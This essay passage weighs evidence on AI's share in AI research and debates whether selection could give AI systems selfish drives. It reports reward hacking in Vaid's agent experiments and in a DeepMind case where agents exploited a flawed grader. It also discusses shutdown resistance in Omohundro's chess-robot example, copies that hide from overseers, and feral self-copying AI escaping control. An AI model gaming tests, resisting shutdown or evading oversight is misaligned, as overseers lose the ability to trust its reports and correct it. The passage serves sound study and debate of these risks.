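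Naam is right that test results can't simply be read as forecasts of useful work, but his comparison probably overstates the gap. He inferred many of the time horizons from models' scores on a general index. His estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, about as long as the tasks that METR's best public models in November completed only half the time. A model's time horizon at 80 per cent success is always shorter than its horizon at 50 per cent, so some of the gap comes from his extrapolation. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete, for instance because the idea behind an experiment was wrong.

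Other tests of quality agree with OpenAI's figures. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by AI. This is a harder standard than passing automatic tests, because a change can work and still be clumsy or confusing for the next programmer. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the company Anthropic, scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

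METR's November update also included some tasks with no simple test of success. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at designing evaluations too. Their best designs are now "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it.

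Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. This fits the way models learn, and if the chasm lasted, it would seriously limit the claim about all human skills. But it may not last. People also learn open-ended work without an automatic score, from teachers, colleagues and a fairly small number of their own mistakes, so there is no obvious reason why a machine never could. The chasm could also keep growing while AI improves at both kinds of task, if models get better at mathematics faster than at judgement.

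The Rundown AI reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, more than many researchers earn in a day. Yet in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical and the respondents' own jobs weren't at risk, but the result suggests that they value the agents highly.

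### AI's share in building AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on one skill, the design of better machines. An AI with this skill could set off the explosion even if it lacked many other human skills. The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

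On an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it had no control group to separate AI's effect from that of the staff and computing power Anthropic gained over the same period. When METR included models from other developers, the estimated rate fell to 1.4 times the earlier one. The difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

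Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which it and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine.

METR has since run a much smaller but more controlled study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older one got in eight. Because the assignment was random, the model probably caused the difference. But this was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits AI best.

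Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the main ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

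AI now speeds up its own development, as Good foresaw, but mostly by carrying out work that people choose and check. This doesn't mean an explosion has begun. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast and the figure stayed there, each year would produce roughly twenty months' worth of progress. That gain would be remarkable but steady. In an explosion, each generation of models would speed up research further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

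Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this could happen within a year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, Good's loop.) He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This is important evidence, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, and a bottleneck may not be visible until work piles up behind it. If AI writes and runs experiments ten times as fast, for example, there may be a shortage of computer chips, or of people with the judgement to choose among the results. In a small example from mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after it released its mathematical results in October. A proof checker can take over the checking of formal proofs, but there is no equivalent for a research programme.

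METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is still more worrying than Anthropic's own account in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much work people hand over

Adoption of AI lags far behind its abilities. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, rising to more than 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported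 any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

These surveys measure how many people and businesses use AI, not how much skill they have handed over to it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy one email a month and a programmer who no longer writes any code both count as users. Each business also counts once, however much it uses AI, so total use can grow quickly while the share of businesses using it barely changes. The profit figure is hard to interpret because businesses may pass savings on to customers when they compete. AI could transform translation without making agencies richer if every agency halved both its costs and its prices.

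Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, connect the software to its records and persuade doctors to trust it. None of this gets much quicker when the model improves. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, which wrote their procedures recently, employ people who like the technology and can check much of the work automatically. Adoption could therefore be very fast in AI research and slow nearly everywhere else.

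This partly explains why forecasts differ so much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they roughly mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best researchers without AI. They changed their forecasts after METR's assessment. If the rate of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of them had written earlier.

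The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. These dates are close to Moravec's for when machines would match the human skills that are hardest for them, although he included physical skills.

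The forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because AI could transform AI research in 2027 and still need many years to become better than the best therapists, judges and head teachers. However, most people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also expect it to speed up everything that follows, which would make 2050 far too late a date for that. The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment and the mathematical results of that autumn, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. But Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on an estimate that METR itself considers very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress was only 1.3 times the old one.

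### What "all human skills" leaves out

Some roles may require a human by definition, however capable machines become. A patient's consent to an operation has to come from the patient. A witness in court has to have seen what happened and answer for her account, which a camera cannot do even if its recording is more accurate. Being a parent involves more than feeding, teaching and comforting a child well, so a nanny who does these things better than the child's mother does not become the mother.

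Consenting to one's own operation, testifying about an accident and being a child's parent all require a standing that we give to particular people. This limits the roles machines can fill, but not the skills they can have. A machine might explain the operation better than any surgeon, remember the accident better than any witness and look after children with endless patience, and still lack that standing. Standing can change, since courts could decide to hear testimony from an AI system and people already become parents by adoption. A patient's own consent is the least likely of the three to pass to machines, because consent given by anyone else, human or machine, would not be the patient's own.

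People may also keep some work because they prefer a human to do it. Computers have played chess better than any grandmaster for decades, but spectators still watch human players. Such preferences protect a few activities, but probably not many of the ones people do for a living, because few people care who does work such as calculating their tax.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects more generally in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), arguing that the human ability to achieve goals lies mostly in society, with its tools, accumulated knowledge and division of labour, rather than in individual brains. No single person can make a computer from raw materials. It takes miners, chemists, engineers, lorry drivers and banks, as well as machines built earlier. A machine that was better than any one person would therefore still be far less capable than humanity. Vinding also doubts that a single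 AI system could outgrow the rest of the economy by rewriting its own software.

This is a good reason to be careful when comparing one model with one expert. Claude's contribution to research at Anthropic depends on data centres, electricity, chips made in Taiwan and employees who check its work. An AI system that wanted to improve itself without people would need to replace or obtain all of these, and the slowest part would limit the rest. This also favours Butler's picture of machines as limbs, since it is the whole system of people and equipment that has grown more powerful over the centuries.

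But Vinding's argument does not show that people will remain important to the economy. Machines could take over one role after another until the economy worked much as before with hardly any human labour. Copies of many systems could divide the work between them, as people do, so no single system would have to do everything. Ability would still lie in the whole economy, which could then run without people.

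## Whether selection would give machines selfish drives

A machine could have every human skill and still not care whether it survived or who was in charge. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Big Think that the fear of a robot takeover projects alpha-male psychology onto the idea of intelligence. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his view that intelligence and the will to power are "two traits that just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens". Human intelligence came with competitive drives because it evolved through natural selection, a competitive process.

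*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives a fuller version of the argument. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. AI systems have no such history, so they have no survival instinct. Zador and LeCun also note that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and that orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species sometimes fight over females, which Zador and LeCun take as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

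The elephants are good evidence that intelligence does not require a drive to dominate. They are not evidence about self-preservation, because an elephant with no interest in rank still avoids danger. The argument also assumes that drives can come only from selection, but engineers can produce traits that first evolved in animals, as they did with flight. A machine might protect itself because doing so helps it achieve some other goal, which is called instrumental convergence, or because it learned from text written by people who fear death. *Instrumental succession* (2026) restates the contrast between evolved humans and engineered AI. That contrast is accurate for AI so far, but selection could still begin.

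### Hendrycks's case that selection will shape AI

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection is likely to give machines selfish drives. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

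He supports the first premise by checking AI against Lewontin's conditions for natural selection:

- Variation: armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many different AI agents.
- Retention: developers base new systems on old ones. Hendrycks says this condition does not require reproduction, so it is enough if one AI imitates another, or if a company trains a new model from scratch on data it has used before.
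- Differential fitness: some systems spread more than others, because they are useful, because they only seem useful, or because they are hard to turn off.

His example of the last trait is a pair of AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other built into a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if nobody planned this. Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options and will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Other firms then copy the rival or lose business to it.

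For the second premise, Hendrycks points to animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother then mates again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Selection sometimes favours helping others, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would protect people from AI. One of them is kinship. Hamilton's rule states when a gene for helping relatives will spread:

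rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what the other gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection favors helping a brother only if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. Two identical copies of an AI would have an r of 1, so selection could favor a copy sacrificing itself whenever another copy gained more than the first lost. Between a person and an AI, r is roughly zero, so kin selection would make AIs loyal to one another but not to us.

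AIs might also help people because they expect favours in return. Hendrycks accepts that this could work while people have something to offer, but notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. He also considers whether selection between groups could favour AIs that cooperate with people, but argues that groups made only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups once people contributed nothing.

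The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. His own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Browsers vary, new versions inherit from old ones, and Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out. But no browser has developed a drive to gain power, and Chrome spread mostly because people liked it.

His definition of selfishness is also broad. It covers any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it, and he says it often applies when an AI does a task and leaves a person jobless. By that standard, a popular washing machine that put laundresses out of work was selfish. Unemployment is a serious harm, but it isn't evidence that a machine would resist being turned off.

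### Domestication and control of reproduction

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but cattle breeding meets them too. Those conditions are enough to show that selection occurs, but to predict selfishness, Hendrycks needs selection that nobody is guiding.

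Boudry and Friederich use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Its dimensions include how faithful the copying is, how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait usually have only small effects on success. A population can be close to Darwin's model on some dimensions but not others, and AI is far from it on several. Engineers make large changes on purpose, companies borrow ideas from rivals so that lines of descent become tangled, and people decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the last difference matters most.

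They therefore compare AI with domesticated animals. By the usual biological test, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, because most choose their own mates. Dogs meet it, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. This is selection by Lewontin's standard, and it has produced the opposite of a selfish animal. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own again are called feral.

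A domesticated animal or machine can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeder wants, and most buyers of AI want it to be helpful and obedient.

Breeders can also produce traits that nobody wanted. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Something similar could happen if people select AI systems for how they seem. Hendrycks warns that systems could spread by telling users what they want to hear, and Boudry agrees that current models are sycophantic. Flattery is not a drive to survive, but it shows that people who control which systems are copied may still not control the traits those systems have.

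Boudry and Friederich also reject the idea that competition between companies amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. The comparison with airlines helps only if buyers and regulators can see the danger. A plane crash is obvious and kills customers, whereas a model that slightly misleads its users might please them for years. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers do not fully understand how it works.

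An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is close to circular, because an AI would pretend only if it already had selfish aims to hide. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses deception to explain how selfishness first arose. It is less reassuring if a little selfishness could arise by accident, because removing the systems that visibly show it would leave selfish systems that don't. Boudry and Friederich respond that selfishness would then have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

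They do agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make advanced AIs selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. They add that very intelligent machines might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. A single machine in full control could probably do so, but many rival machines might fail, just as intelligent governments have often failed to stop arms races that none of them wanted.

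### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. Its abstract defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control weakens. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the three researchers are more worried about both cases.

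They object to the comparison with farm animals because breeders have mostly selected for traits that do not affect people's control over the animals. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at opening gates. But people will breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a press release about the article, says that such selection would make AI more able to deceive people and escape.

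In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a commentary that *PNAS* published in July, Boudry replies that people have been selecting chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is true, but a chess program can only choose chess moves. Companies are now selecting AI agents for planning, writing software and finding flaws in computer systems, which are the abilities an agent would need to escape. Boudry's better point is that being able to escape would not make an AI want to. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry show how breeding could remove an obstacle to escape, but they still need to explain why an AI would try.

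An AI may not need a selfish wish to behave selfishly. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make the mammals it infects bite, which helps it spread. Selection could likewise favour an AI that took computing power from people, if doing so led to more copies of it. This is plausible in an ecosystem scenario, where AIs compete to copy themselves. In a breeder scenario, where people choose which AIs are copied, they would normally remove the ones that took resources against their wishes first.

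It is not always obvious which scenario applies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The agents can also improve the way they rewrite themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which measure how well an agent fixes bugs and solves coding problems, so people still decide what counts as success. He is right about this program, but it no longer needs human programmers to produce new variants, and it automates part of a breeder's work.

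The two sides also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose files are public. Müller and his co-authors say that this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, while social media platforms select for attention and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without a central plan, and that their different wishes produced many breeds. A variety of breeders should make it less likely that every AI ends up selfish.

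This seems right for traits the breeders disagree about, but some traits could spread under almost any breeder. A system that makes its users reluctant to give it up will tend to last whether they bought it for companionship, accounting or fraud. Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry thinks this is a misleading way to describe plants that serve human wishes. The plants have no plan, but people can still end up with a product that is bad for them and hard to quit.

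### How removal changes what survives

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's most important warning is that any attempt to stop AI from copying itself would favour copies that get round it, unless the attempt worked every time. Widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the copies of an AI system have a change that makes them copy themselves 10 per cent faster than the others. The ratio of changed copies to ordinary ones starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After n rounds it is:

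(1/99) × 1.1^n

After 50 rounds, the variant makes up 54 per cent of all copies. After 100 rounds, it outnumbers the other copies by about 139 to 1, so it makes up just over 99 per cent. If a round takes an hour, 100 rounds take about four days. If each round is a new model, with one new model a month, they take more than eight years.

If overseers find and remove 20 per cent of the variant's copies each round, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so it shrinks. In a population of a million, the variant would go from 10,000 copies to less than one in about 73 rounds. The ratio shrinks as long as the overseers remove more than one in eleven of the variant's copies, or about 9 per cent, in every round.

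But the example assumes that the overseers can tell which copies to remove. If they removed 20 per cent of all copies at random, the variant would spread as before. The example also assumes that the variant never gets better at hiding. Suppose one copy in a million has a further change that hides it from the overseers without slowing its copying. If it survives the first few rounds, when bad luck could easily wipe it out, its descendants would outnumber all other copies after about 145 rounds. Without the overseers, hiding would give it no advantage over the visible variant.

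Partial control can work well against a fixed target and fail against one that changes. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the faster copies have motives, since they might simply have smaller files. Selection for copying would favour a drive to survive only if some variants had such a drive, passed it on and left more copies because of it.

### The exchange over precaution

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding could go wrong, because testers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and might miss a rare failure with catastrophic results. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million uses. It would have a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 10,000 uses without a failure, but if people used it a billion times a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily.

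In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. But a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one bad dog, while a company that misjudges a model may run it in millions of places at once.

Boudry also argues that an AI system has no stake in deceiving people, since its future spread does not depend on whether it succeeds. A moth with mimetic wings leaves more offspring if the mimicry works, but a language model in use leaves no offspring. This is mostly true within a single conversation but less true of models as a whole, because companies keep the methods that produced models people liked and that passed their tests. If some models do well by seeming honest without being honest, developers could unknowingly preserve whatever made them that way. Boudry notes that AI companies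 train against deceptive behaviour when they discover it, so deception seems to reduce a model's chances of spreading, but this applies only to the behaviour they discover.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, that people should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society. Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed people. This objection is a good reason not to base policy on every imaginable disaster, but a weaker reason to allow self-copying agents, which have few benefits that supervised copying could not provide.

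The two sides agree on that policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, but expects that some will eventually get out, by accident or on purpose. He does not think this would be the end of the world. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have coexisted with antivirus software for decades without causing a global catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks obedient AIs could help hunt down the feral ones.

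Parasites sometimes destroy their hosts. Biologists blame a fungal disease for the probable extinction of about 90 species of amphibians in the last half-century. The fungus can survive wiping out one species because it also lives on others. Feral AI would at first depend on people to run power stations and data centres, which would limit how much harm it could do without harming itself. That limit would disappear if machines took over those jobs. Even a feral AI that never threatened human survival could be very difficult to get rid of. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, compares this difficulty to that of eradicating infectious diseases. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

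### Parasites in Tierra

The best evidence that blind selection can produce selfish programs comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It ran small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions. The simulation sometimes flipped a bit at random, and when memory filled up, it removed programs, usually the oldest first.

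Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions, because it had lost the part that did the copying. It ran its neighbours' copying instructions instead, and since it was shorter, it could copy itself faster. When parasites became common, they ran short of hosts. Some hosts became resistant, and later programs caused parasites to copy them, though Ray had designed none of this.

Tierra had variation, heredity and selection by its simulated environment, and it shows that exploitation needs no intelligence, intention or fear of death. But Ray had designed its programming language so that randomly changed programs would often still work, whereas most ordinary software breaks after a few random changes to its instructions. The programs also could not run outside the simulation and had no human users to please. These differences make Tierra poor evidence of how likely blind selection is to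 start among today's AI systems, though it is good evidence of what such selection can do.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems based on language models copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instruction. These experiments show that current systems can reproduce, and a copied model inherits nearly everything from the original. But selection requires differences between copies, so it cannot act on identical ones. The ability to copy is a reason to control copying, but it is not evidence that copying has already produced a selfish drive.

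### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without reproducing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Most gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An honest agent could report the bad test or submit a correct program that failed it.

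When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs and whether the system had accepted each one. If the record showed an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too. If the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated.

Rejecting cheats had a limited effect. When an AI reviewer judged the programs, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and learn a working method from the record. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the bad test every time.

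Vaid also put agents into networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' work, and planted one that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30 per cent in networks without.

The agents varied in whether they cheated, and accepted cheats spread more than rejected ones, so there was something like selection among ways of working. Heredity was much weaker. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the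 rule on the second problem. The models' weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour, never changed, and no agent produced another agent.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, in which nobody seems to have planted the cheat. A hundred agents were working on 71 mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. DeepMind's researchers report that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

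Under Hendrycks's definition, imitation is enough for retention, so both cases count as a very short-lived kind of evolution. But only a trick evolved, not a kind of AI with an interest in its own survival. Vaid's results are more troubling for the idea of domestication. This was a breeder scenario, because people had set the rules and the test, yet the automatic test rewarded what the rules forbade. If a company later trained a model on the accepted programs, the trick could become part of the model and pass to its successors. No one yet knows whether that would cause lasting misbehaviour.

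Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for this kind of danger by asking "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to it last, whether it has a way to produce new variations, whether some variants do better than others, and whether it can act on the outside world. Vaid's agents met some of these criteria but could not start new copies. Rana and Singh also say developers should keep records of descent for the prompts, memories and modified models behind powerful agents, and should not let an agent obtain computing power on its own.

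## Whether a machine needs human-like traits to be dangerous

A machine can be dangerous without having evolved, as a lorry with failed brakes is, and a virus can kill people without having a mind. People who fear a takeover are worried about a different danger, a machine that works against people without being told to and gets round their attempts to stop it. Butler's Cellarius expected the machines that inherit the earth to be free of envy and greed. Critics of the takeover fear often reply that a machine could threaten us in this way only if it were much more like a person. Different critics think it would need consciousness, emotions, real desires, general intelligence, or goals that persist over time. A machine could have some of these traits without the others, and not all of them would make it more dangerous.

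### Consciousness and real desires

The philosopher John Searle argued in 2014 that superintelligent computers will never rise up and kill us by themselves. He relied on his older Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers convince the Chinese speakers outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

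Searle accepted that a computer can fly planes and win at chess without being conscious. But if we fear a superintelligence with malicious motives, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and he argued that it cannot be real without consciousness. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes his argument at length. Searle agreed that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. He denied only that machines could set out to do so from their own beliefs and desires, because he thought they had none.

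The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, argues that the Chinese room argument doesn't rule out an uprising even if it is sound. Searle has admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate would need something inside it that functioned like beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires ("z" for zombie). If a person can come to want humanity dead, her duplicate can come to z-want it, and will then act just as she would.

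Chess programs are a more ordinary example. Programmers let a program play many fast games against itself and keep the settings that win. The program may then start putting both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although nobody told it to. Knowing that it has only a z-desire to do so doesn't help its opponent. The example also weakens Searle's distinction between killing that a person programs and killing that a machine sets out to do, because the programmers chose the goal of winning but not the moves. In the same way, a machine given a harmless goal could find a harmful way to reach it.

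Searle is probably right that malice requires a mind. This matters when deciding whether to blame a machine, but a machine can endanger us without malice. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor is as sure as Searle that today's AI has no inner life, and she calls an AI tool "dark inside". Yet she agrees that putting powerful and unreliable AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure or defence is dangerous.

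The Conscious Entities blog post *It's not Intelligence* argues that a takeover would need desires, plans and intentions, which computers can only imitate. A reader replied that an imitation would be enough. The blogger answered that ants and bees imitate intention very well, but an ants' nest would do badly against a human city. The ants would indeed lose, but because they cannot adapt to most of what a city could do to them. A machine that could adapt would be dangerous whether or not it really intended anything.

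Consciousness might still add to the danger indirectly. If a machine could suffer, people would have a moral reason not to switch it off, and many might leave it running even if it only seemed to suffer.

### Emotions

Few people become chess champions without a passion for the game, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no such passion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1989 Kasparov had called it ridiculous to think that a machine would ever beat him, arguing that intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov would have found the move by feel, but the computer found it by searching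 through huge numbers of positions.

Emotions have uses, and a machine might find other ways to get the same benefits. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) describes how this could happen with revenge. Without feeling anger, a machine in a conflict might change its own goals so that it valued retaliation, even when retaliating harmed it, and then let its opponents see the change. This would make its threats credible, so others would be less likely to attack it.

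So a machine does not need emotions to compete with us or to retaliate. But it does need something to aim at.

### Goals without hostility

Omohundro argues that a machine needs only a goal and enough intelligence to pursue it to be dangerous. He imagines a robot that cares only about playing chess, and says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could play no more games. It would try to get more computers and energy to help it play, and would have no reason to care who gets hurt. It would also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts.

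The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called tendencies such as self-protection "basic AI drives." The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. People usually file their tax returns to keep out of trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. A machine could likewise avoid being switched off because doing so serves its goals, without feeling any urge to survive.

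Bostrom split the argument into two claims. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom leaves open whether there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being. Even if there are, he argues, a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp them.

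This thesis is about which goals machines could have, not which they will have, as Bostrom says in a note. He did think a machine with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values. Language models have complicated this, since they learn a great deal about human values from text, although a machine can have that knowledge without sharing the values.

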